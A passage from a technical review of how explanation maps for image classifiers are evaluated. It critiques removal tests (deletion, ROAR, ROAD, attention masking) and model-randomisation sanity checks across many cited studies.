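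In the experiments with vision transformers too, ShapBPT's better deletion and insertion scores are stronger evidence of faithfulness than its tidier maps. Rashid and colleagues describe ShapBPT's maps as clear and focused, and the other methods' maps as confused because they put a lot of relevance on the background. But a transformer may use the background, in which case the untidy maps would be the accurate ones.

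Their preference study had 20 participants, all graduate students with some background in machine learning. For each of four images, participants ranked four unlabelled maps from most to least helpful for understanding the prediction.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP grid | 6% | 3.24 |

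The students clearly preferred ShapBPT to the grid, with a p-value of about 0.00008. The p-values against Grad-CAM and LIME were 0.079 and 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The students said they liked the crisp maps with little noise or blur. Their preferences measure plausibility, and they could not check what ResNet50 had used.

### O-Shap: no reported removal scores

Zhou and colleagues evaluated O-Shap on five image datasets and one table of census data. They name AOPC as one of their measures but report no AOPC values. Their main table covers one dataset, ImageNet-S50, and mostly compares the maps with annotated objects:

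| Measure (higher is better) | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance inside the object | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Match with a box around the object | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |

h-SHAP is an earlier hierarchical variant of SHAP. O-Shap was clearly ahead on outlines, level with SHAP on the share of relevance inside the object, and well behind on boxes. Zhou and colleagues also report an AUC (area under a curve), where O-Shap leads with 0.587, but they don't say which curve, so it can't count as a deletion or insertion score.

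They judge the maps for brain scans and photographs of faces by eye. In one scan, SHAP spread relevance across the brain while O-Shap concentrated it on the tumour, and they conclude that SHAP failed. That conclusion is right only if the classifier used the tumour, which a removal test could have checked.

The census data describe 48,842 people with 14 features each. Zhou and colleagues drew one graph of the correlations between features and another of the correlations between relevance scores, and the two looked more alike for O-Shap than for SHAP. But a faithful map doesn't have to reproduce the correlations in the data. If years of schooling and highest degree are closely related and the model uses only one of them, the other should get no relevance, even though giving both similar scores would match the data better.

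### What a fair comparison between levels needs

Every method in the comparison should rank the same regions at a given level. A pixel map can be included by adding up or averaging its scores inside each region. Asking two segmentation programs for the same number of regions isn't enough. In an example from *SUPERVISE* (2026), a framework for evaluating superpixels (small regions of similar pixels), two programs asked for 350 superpixels produced 356 and 427. To study the effect of the regions themselves, one can keep the method fixed and vary the regions, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does by testing LIME with different segmentations.

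*DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of models that read documents, removes an equal percentage of the features at each step so that inputs with different numbers of features can be compared. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) similarly divides superpixels of mineral grains into 20 groups with about the same number in each. Removing equal numbers of regions works well if they are similar in size, but nested regions often aren't, so the curve should be plotted against the share of pixels replaced.

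The ranking then has to change too, to relevance per pixel. In the earlier example of a large sky and a small eye, the sky has twice the total relevance, but the eye has 100 times as much per pixel. On a curve over area, the eye should go first, because removing it should cause a large drop for very little area. If contributions add up, ranking by relevance per pixel gives the highest possible score, because any other order puts a flatter stretch of the curve before a steeper one, and swapping them raises the score. The study of mineral grains ranks its superpixels by average relevance, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) suggests the average as one way to stop large regions from dominating.

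Some maps score no better than a random order. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 had a deletion score of 0.544, while a random order had 0.508 (lower is better). The difference may partly reflect the shape of the removed areas, because the random order removed scattered pixels and Grad-CAM highlights connected areas. For a region map, comparing against a random order of whole regions avoids this problem.

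One shuffle per image isn't reliable. The study of mineral grains averages three, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) uses 100. The 2019 paper also found that AOPC varied a great deal from image to image, even when the average over many images was precise. A paper should therefore report how often relevance beats the random order on single images, as well as by how much on average. Results also vary when the replacement is random noise. Shanklin and colleagues' formal definition of AOPC averages over the possible replacements, which in practice means repeating each removal with several draws of noise.

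A nested explanation should be scored at each level, because a single score can hide a level that does no better than chance. Scores from different levels aren't directly comparable, since smaller regions have an advantage on a curve plotted against area. In the example with four regions, the same exact map scored 5.5 with large regions and 8.4 with small ones. Methods should therefore be compared within a level, and a higher score at a finer level doesn't by itself mean that the finer explanation is more faithful.

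**Checking that the levels agree** takes two steps. First, a large region's relevance should equal the sum of its parts' relevance, unless the method states another rule. The second step requires running the model with regions removed. *Beyond Pixels* (2024), which introduces a version of LIME with hierarchical segments, uses both single deletion and removal in sequence. Applied at two levels, single deletion would show how much the model's output drops after removing a large region and after removing each of its parts alone.

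For the classifier that needs only half of the horse's head, removing either half changes nothing, but removing the whole head lowers the score by 0.8. As with the head-or-body classifier, no map whose part scores add up to the score of the whole can match all these drops. Reporting the drops for both the halves and the whole head shows where the evidence in a region overlaps, and so where the division of relevance between its parts is a matter of convention.

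## Do removal tests measure the explanation or the model's reaction to unnatural inputs?

The class score can drop after a removal for two reasons. The removed part may have held evidence that the model used, or the altered image may be so unlike the training images that the model fails on it regardless of what was removed. AOPC, deletion and similar scores can't distinguish between the two.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much a model's reaction to unnatural inputs can lower its accuracy. ResNet-50 classifies 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New copies of the network, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held most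 of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it.

When a tester compares two maps, the effects of the damage cancel out only if both orders of removal leave equally unnatural images. Heavy damage can also reduce the score to its minimum before the order of removal has any effect.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) distinguishes inputs that are merely unlikely from inputs that violate known constraints, such as a negative value for a quantity that can't be negative. It measures the second kind by the share of altered inputs that break a stated constraint. Black is a valid value for any pixel in a photograph, so that share could be zero even when the altered images are full of black squares and confuse the classifier.

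### Flatworms and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blackened patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle when randomly blackened patches made the image resemble one. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blackened first, and with a quarter of the image black they had little relation to the original picture.

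Jain and colleagues ran a removal test on ResNet-50 with four LIME maps. One explained ResNet-50 itself, one explained a copy trained from a different random start, one explained a different type of network, and one was random. Removing parts of the image according to each map changed ResNet-50's answers at about the same rate, so the test didn't distinguish a map of the network from random numbers.

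The maps may have been poor too, because LIME also works by hiding regions. When Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the maps agreed with one another hardly more than random maps did.

### What the shape of the hole reveals

Removing the evidence that a map marks can still reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give an example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, in which a classifier has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and the tester paints over it, but the position of the paint still shows which side the object was on.

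They also measured how much real masks reveal by training a network only on the masks, which mark the pixels a relevance map selected. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

They describe the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing tells us about another. For class C, mask M and altered image x′,

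I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The tester wants to measure only the first term on the right, which is the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the class information in the mask's shape. The third term offsets the second, but is close to zero when the missing pixels are easy to spot in the altered image, as they are with a constant fill.

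This leak matters most when the tester retrains the classifier, because the new classifier can learn to classify images by their masks. If the tester removes the most relevant pixels first, the leak keeps accuracy high and makes a good map look bad. If the tester removes the least relevant pixels first, high accuracy counts in the map's favour, so the leak makes the map look better than it is. In one comparison of four maps, the same map ranked worst when the most relevant pixels were removed first and best when the least relevant were removed first.

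### Four replacement rules on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much the replacement rule matters for a vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into patches and applies attention to them. They trained it on breast MRI scans labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They used 792 of the 1,022 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing.

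The comparison covers seven methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only attention weights, the first from the last layer and the second combined across layers. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR also use the gradient for a particular class. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine gradients with the network's internal features.

The four replacement rules were:

- **Black:** a value of −10 on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, which is darker than anything in the test scans.
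- **White:** a value of +10, brighter than anything in them.
- **Minimum:** the darkest value in the scan itself.
- **Attention masking:** no new value. The transformer's attention skips the patch, so it plays no part in the computation.

The next table gives deletion scores (lower is better).

| Order of removal | Black | White | Minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
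| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat random order by only 0.009, and their confidence intervals overlapped. The gap was 0.176 with attention masking. The scores with black patches are also close to one third. Scores are averaged over the three classes, so if the test recorded the probability of each scan's own class, a model that ignored the scan would score exactly 1/3. The first few black patches probably made the scan unusable for the classifier.

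Poolpol and colleagues' table shows that the replacement rule greatly changed the distance from random order. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the rule. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM took the first two places under all four rules, and the differences between them were smaller than the uncertainty. Filling with the scan's own minimum gave a gap from random order of 0.153, nearly as large as with attention masking, so much of the problem with filling in black came from the extreme value and not from using a constant.

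They prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely and separates the methods better. Better separation doesn't prove that the resulting ranking is right, since nobody knows which patches the model used.

The study's other finding concerns what a map is meant to explain. A class-specific map shows the evidence for one class, such as "malignant", while a class-agnostic map shows what the model attended to in general. The deletion test records the probability of one class, which gives class-specific maps an advantage. Poolpol and colleagues therefore also averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes, ignoring the gradients' signs. These are the deletion scores with attention masking:

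| Method | Class-specific | Class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Last-layer Attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention Rollout | – | 0.413 |

Grad-CAM's lead over plain attention disappeared once it lost access to the class. A paper that compares the two kinds directly may be measuring that access and not the quality of the method. (GMAR's class-specific score is 0.412 in another of the paper's tables, for what appears to be the same test.)

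Insertion also favoured Grad-CAM, with 0.637 against 0.505 for random order. Over the first 30% of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead.

The study covers one task and one architecture, and the classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues rightly answer that an explanation should be faithful to a weak model too. But when a model starts with low confidence, its confidence can't fall as far, so the gaps could be quite different for a better model.

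### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' own remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a relevance map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most relevant 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The retrained network has been trained on inputs with features removed, so low accuracy should mean that the removal destroyed information. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, by removing the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this worst possible ranking look like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they began removing the informative features.

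On three large photograph collections, gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) all did worse than random removal. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of several noisy copies of an image, did clearly better.

ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains, so a faithful map can appear to fail. Suppose a network recognises horses only by their heads. A faithful map marks the heads, ROAR removes them, and a network retrained without them learns to recognise bodies, so accuracy stays high. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence causes this problem, but they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model.

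Song, Cha and Seo (2023) give a counterexample to RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR) in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. An input has two random bits, and the label always equals the first. Half the models use the first bit and the rest use the second. A faithful map marks the bit its model uses. When that is the second bit, ROAR removes it, and the retrained model can still predict the label from the first. A rule that marks the first bit for every model gets a perfect score, although it contains no information about any of them. ROAR therefore measures how well a map finds what is informative in the data, and a model may not use all of that information.

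Song and colleagues also blurred relevance maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing improved one method's result.

A blurred map removes solid patches instead of scattered pixels. To see what this does on its own, Song and colleagues ran ROAR on bird photographs without any relevance map:

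| Share of image removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Both removals are blind, but the rectangle looks like a far better explanation. Some of the blurred maps may really have been better, because smoothing can make a noisy estimate more accurate without adding information. Still, the rectangles show that shape alone can produce a large difference. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so shape may also have helped those methods.

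### A recursive version for text

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapts ROAR to handle redundant evidence. If a film review contains both "great" and "liked", a model may need only one of them. Recursive ROAR masks the top 10% of the words, retrains the model, and computes new relevance scores from the retrained model before masking the next 10%. If the original model relied on "great", the retrained one has to rely on "liked", and a faithful method will mark that word next. Recursive ROAR recovered the correct order of removal on the artificial data with 16 features, while ordinary ROAR did not.

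They tested four ways of scoring words on eight datasets, with an older recurrent network and with RoBERTa, a transformer. Their summary score is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, as a percentage of the largest possible area. A score of zero means the method did no better than random. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored −14% on the recurrent network and 57% on RoBERTa. No method was best in every case, so a method's good result on one model is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

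Masking words can also leak the class. If a method masks "bad" in negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" is probably positive. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

They also state that their test evaluates a model architecture, not a single trained model. Recursion worsens this problem because each map after the first round explains a newly trained model. Recursive ROAR can therefore compare methods, but it can't test a particular map that a user already has.

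### Keeping the relevant pixels instead

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) attributes ROAR's surprising results mainly to negative relevance. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features with strongly negative scores stay in the image, even though they are often informative.

For example, suppose a dataset has ten classes of 100 pictures each, and a tow hitch appears in 80 truck pictures, 20 car pictures and no others. A good map gives the hitch positive relevance for "truck" and negative relevance for "car", so ROAR removes it from the trucks and leaves it on the cars. This raises the chance that a picture with a hitch shows a car from 20% to 100%, and the retrained network can use the hitch to recognise cars. The effect depends on the number of classes. With ten, the hitch's information about whether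 a picture shows a car rises from 0.007 to 0.069 bits, but with only cars and trucks it would fall from 0.28 to 0.11 bits.

Cai and colleagues propose to keep the most relevant pixels, remove the rest and retrain, so higher accuracy indicates a better map. To reduce computation and stay closer to the original network, they also fine-tune that network instead of training a new one. The fastest version trains only the last layer on 10% of the training images and is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

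They first tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the image) and integrated gradients on three small image collections. With 90% of the pixels removed, ROAR again ranked all three below random order. Every version that kept the relevant pixels ranked integrated gradients first.

They then tested two pretrained networks on ImageNet, ResNet50 and the transformer SwinT, fine-tuning only the last layer. The score is the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the most relevant pixels and one for removing them, and a larger area is better.

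| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Gradient × input | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Expected gradients | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated gradients did very poorly on SwinT, possibly because effects cancel along the straight path the method takes from a blank image to the input. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², the gradient is zero at every point between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so both features get zero relevance even though changing either one alone changes the output. Adding noise moves the path off this line, which may be why the smoothed version did well.

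The argument for the new test is partly circular. Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to perform best, and they count that result as evidence that the test works. The fill value was also the blank baseline that integrated gradients uses, which favors that method. The collapse on SwinT is more reassuring, because nobody had wanted that result.

Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels, and found that it barely separated the methods. In a longer version of their paper, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed signed maps with squared ones, which have no negative scores. This made ROAR look more discriminating than it was. But neither reply addresses the shape of the mask. The kept pixels can form an outline that reveals the class, which raises the map's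 score in this test.

### Filling holes from their surroundings

Rong and colleagues try to make removed pixels hard to detect. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't identify the filled pixels by their exact averages.

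On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, removing the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 with a constant fill and retraining, and 0.61 with ROAD's fill. With ROAD's fill, retraining no longer changed the rankings much (the correlations between rankings with and without it were 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders), so they dropped it. ROAD took 33 seconds per method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR, because it skips retraining, although its fill is slower to compute than a constant.

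Two versions of a test can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement doesn't show that either is correct. Song and colleagues found that ROAR and ROAD share a bias toward blurred maps. Blurring the maps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, even more often than it improved ROAR scores.

A generative model could produce more realistic replacements, but Sarpong and Commey point out that the tester would then have to validate this second model too.

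### Leaving patches out

A vision transformer can process an image with some patches left out. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches this way, the model's prediction usually stayed the same even when large parts of the image were missing. They then repeated the comparison of four LIME maps. Removing patches according to the transformer's own map changed its predictions fastest, followed by the map from a copy trained from a different random start. ResNet-50's map and the random one had little effect. A valid test should produce this order, so the result is stronger evidence that the test is valid than a large gap from random alone.

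*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes too far in stating that dropping patches causes no such bias. Images with half their patches missing are also unfamiliar to a transformer trained on complete images, and Jain and colleagues show only that it handles them well.

The method can't be used on a network like ResNet-50, which needs a complete grid of pixels. Testing a transformer instead wouldn't show whether the ResNet's relevance map is faithful.

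### Changes too small to see

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) alter pixels instead of removing them. They shift every colour value up or down by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in whichever direction the gradient indicates will worsen the prediction. This adversarial attack, a change designed to fool the network, is invisible to people but often changes the network's answer. The tester then restores the original values, starting with the most relevant pixels, and records how fast the probability recovers.

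The test covered 15 combinations of dataset and network. The controls were a random map, which should rank last, and an edge detector, which should rank second to last. Both ranked as expected in all 15 cases. In the deletion test, the random map ranked last in only 2 cases and the edge detector second to last in 3. The recovery curves were also steadier, rising or staying level in 97% of steps, compared with 67% for ordinary insertion.

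SmoothGrad came first on average and plain gradients second. The test itself may explain this. For a very small change, the loss increases by approximately

(size of the change) × (sum of the absolute gradients at the changed pixels)

The best order is therefore to restore pixels roughly from the largest absolute gradient to the smallest, which is nearly the order that a gradient map gives. In the toy classifier, such a test would put the lower right region first, although that region contributed nothing. Nieradzik and colleagues thus measure how sensitive the model is to each pixel, which is a legitimate thing to measure, but a faithful map of contributions can fail their test.

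The inputs are also less natural than they look. The attack barely changes the pixel values, but the pattern it adds is chosen to mislead the network and almost never occurs in ordinary photographs.

### When the unit is a region

Segmentation makes the shape problem worse. If a region follows the outline of a horse, blackening it leaves a horse-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the silhouette. Square patches reveal less of the object's outline. The rectangles in the bird experiment are another reason to compare a region map with a baseline that removes whole regions in random order.

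ROAD's fill works best on small gaps. In a large region, every filled value lies between the values around the border, apart from the added noise, so the inside becomes smooth and loses its texture. A patch of sky still looks like sky after filling, but a horse's head becomes a blur unlike anything in the training data. The fill therefore distorts some regions more than others, regardless of their relevance.

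Attention masking works in whole patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small region such as an eye may share its patch with the surrounding skin. The tester can round each region to the nearest patches, but the finest level of a nested explanation may still be too fine to test. An adversarial test can use regions of any shape, but it will tend to favour large ones because their gradients add up over more pixels.

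### When the unit is a latent factor

Replacing a latent factor means choosing a new value for it and decoding the result. The advantage is that a decoder can draw a complete face with different hair instead of a face with a hole in it. But the decoder is a generative model, so Sarpong and Commey's warning applies. Keeping the fixed residual would leave traces of the old hair, while leaving it out means the tester first has to check the classifier's output on unaltered reconstructions.

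Setting removed factors to a constant such as zero can leak the class under ROAR, because a retrained network may learn which factors are missing. Replacing them with values from another randomly chosen face avoids an obvious marker but can create unlikely combinations of factors. ROAD has no direct equivalent for factors, because they don't have neighbours as pixels do. One could predict a removed factor from the other nine, but if the autoencoder has separated the factors well, the others carry no information about it and the best prediction is its average.

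Attention masking can't remove a factor, because each factor may affect every patch. Small adversarial changes to the code are possible and would probably keep the face realistic, but they would measure how sensitive the classifier is to hair length, for example, not how much this person's hair contributed to the answer.

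## Does the map depend on the model, or only look right?

A removal test alters the input, whereas *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) alters the model. It replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again for the same image. This erases what the network learned in training, so a map that describes what it learned should change. If the map stays the same, it can't help anyone debug the trained network.

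In the main version of this parameter randomisation test, the tester randomises the model layer by layer, from the output layer down to the first, and compares the new map with the original after each layer. Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the rest trained. Adebayo and colleagues ran both versions on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks for digits and pictures of clothing.

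Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird, the bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized. The correlation between the pixel rankings before and after randomization also stayed high if the signs of the scores were ignored. With the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

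In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, although the network had learned nothing about what zeros look like.

### Why an untrained network can draw outlines

Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that has one random filter. At each position, the filter multiplies neighbouring pixels by its weights and adds the results. The network replaces negative sums with zero and adds up the rest. Their filter covers 3 by 3 pixels, but a row of three is enough to see the effect. Suppose the weights are 3, −1 and −1, and the brightness of a long row of pixels jumps from 1 to 5:

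| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter's sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The two negative sums become zero and drop out of the total, which changes the gradients of the pixels in those sums. The gradient is 1 everywhere else, in both the dark and bright parts. The map therefore marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. Many other random filters would give different values in the same place.

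Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value can also reproduce the image in the map. The background pixels of a digit image are zero, so they get zero relevance whatever the model's weights are, and the shape of the digit appears in the map.

An edge detector processes an image without using a classifier, yet its output looks strikingly similar to the maps that some relevance methods produce. Anyone who judged maps by how plausible they look could mistake that output for an explanation.

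### Does a bigger change mean a better map?

Researchers have also used the randomisation test to rank methods, counting a larger change in the map as better. Binder, Weber and colleagues object to this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They ran a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 most relevant patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation and LRP had done poorly on the randomisation test.

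Tests of whether a map depends on the model can favor gradient maps, partly because of how they measure similarity. Many testers use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and is close to zero when the values in the patches are unrelated. A method that ignored the model and drew fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score on the test. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient maps get some of the same advantage.

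The other problem is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers with their trained weights for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can either, so a faithful map has to leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one activation is ten times another, and random weights connect both to the next neuron. By a theorem in the same paper, if the larger one raises that neuron's sum, the chance that the smaller one raises it by at least as much is about 3%.

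Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had barely changed.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, gives results that are easy to misread for this reason. It reports the rank correlation between the original map and the new one, averaged over 40 images:

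| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| And the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

When the whole network was random, the correlation for SmoothGrad fell to 0.26, which suggests that SmoothGrad depends mainly on trained weights in the earlier layers. *FedXCrop* concludes instead that SmoothGrad partly fails, because image structure determines much of its map regardless of what the classifier learned. If that were true, the correlation should have stayed high.

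The choice of images also matters. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. Gradients and guided backpropagation both marked the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. When a picture has only one object, the maps for trained and random networks may both seem to highlight it because there is little else to highlight.

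Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) follows this conclusion and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic.

Whether a map appears to depend on the model can itself depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps from before and after the model was fully randomised had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the overlap between their top 10% of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps with positive values. For example, the maps (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.0, 1.2) have a similarity of 0.95 even though they rank the three features in opposite orders.

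### Two repairs from 2024

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two changes to the test. To reduce the advantage of noisy maps, they average the maps from about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image for each network, then compare the averages. The second change is to randomise the weights from the first layer upwards. Averaging made gradient maps look much less sensitive to the weights and barely affected guided backpropagation. On VGG-16, the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explains only part of the differences.

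The second repair drops the comparison between maps and measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

(complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights

Complexity is the entropy of a histogram of the relevance scores, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. If the trained network's scores are split equally between two bins and the random network's among four, the entropies are 1 bit and 2 bits, and the result is (2 − 1)/1 = 1. A positive result counts in the method's favour.

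This ranking put guided backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original test's order. It also usually ranked a random map lower than the original test did, though not always last. But a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If randomising the network moved all the relevance from the horse to the sky without changing the values, the test would not detect the change.

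Hedström and colleagues checked how consistently each test behaved under small and large disturbances, using 16 combinations of network, dataset and explanation methods. One of the repaired versions beat the original in every combination, though often by less than the uncertainty. The maps from all the relevance methods they tested changed to some extent under randomisation, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no test.

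Passing a randomization check shows that a map depends on the model, but the map can still be wrong. If someone reverses every map a method makes, so that the most relevant pixel becomes the least relevant, the rank correlation between maps from the trained and randomized models stays the same, because both maps are reversed. The entropy doesn't change either. The reversed method therefore passes whenever the original does, yet the two can't both be faithful. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient.

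### Regions bring their own outlines

Regions that follow visible outlines look sensible whatever the classifier does, even if their scores are meaningless. The students who preferred ShapBPT's crisp maps may have been responding partly to the outlines.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows how strong this effect is. It compares the maps of trained networks with those of copies in which every convolutional and linear layer has random weights, on 565 ImageNet photographs. One measure is the rank correlation of the absolute scores. The other compares the edges in the two maps. These are the results for VGG-16:

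| Method | Rank correlation | Similarity of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 | 0.87 |

LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, both score regions here. Their maps kept nearly all their edges when the trained network was replaced with a random one, because the edges came from the segmentation, but KernelSHAP's ranking of the regions changed almost completely. On ResNet-50, the random network's output no longer depended on the regions, so both methods gave every region the same score.

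The alpha-beta rule, which Apicella and colleagues also used with VGG16, kept some of its ranking as well. *Playing the Network Backward* traces the paths along which the rule sends relevance back through the network, and these paths changed almost completely. The similarity appeared only when the rule added them up into a map. But users see the map, so the change in the paths doesn't make the rule suitable for debugging.

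A control for region maps should keep the segmentation and randomise the classifier:

1. Segment the image once and store the regions.
2. Compute each region's relevance with the trained classifier, and again with several fully randomised copies.
3. Compare the lists of region scores, with one number per region.

Comparing one number per region keeps the outlines from affecting the result. If that number is a sum over pixels, large regions can still come first in both lists because of their size, so the tester should compare each region's average relevance per pixel.

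Randomizing the classifier changes O-Shap's tree but not ShapBPT's. For O-Shap, the tester should therefore run the control once with the original tree and once with a new one, because otherwise a change in the map could come from either the tree or the scores. For latent factors, the encoder and decoder stay fixed. LRP gives little relevance to a factor whose value is close to zero, whichever classifier it explains, so the lists will partly agree even when the classifiers differ.

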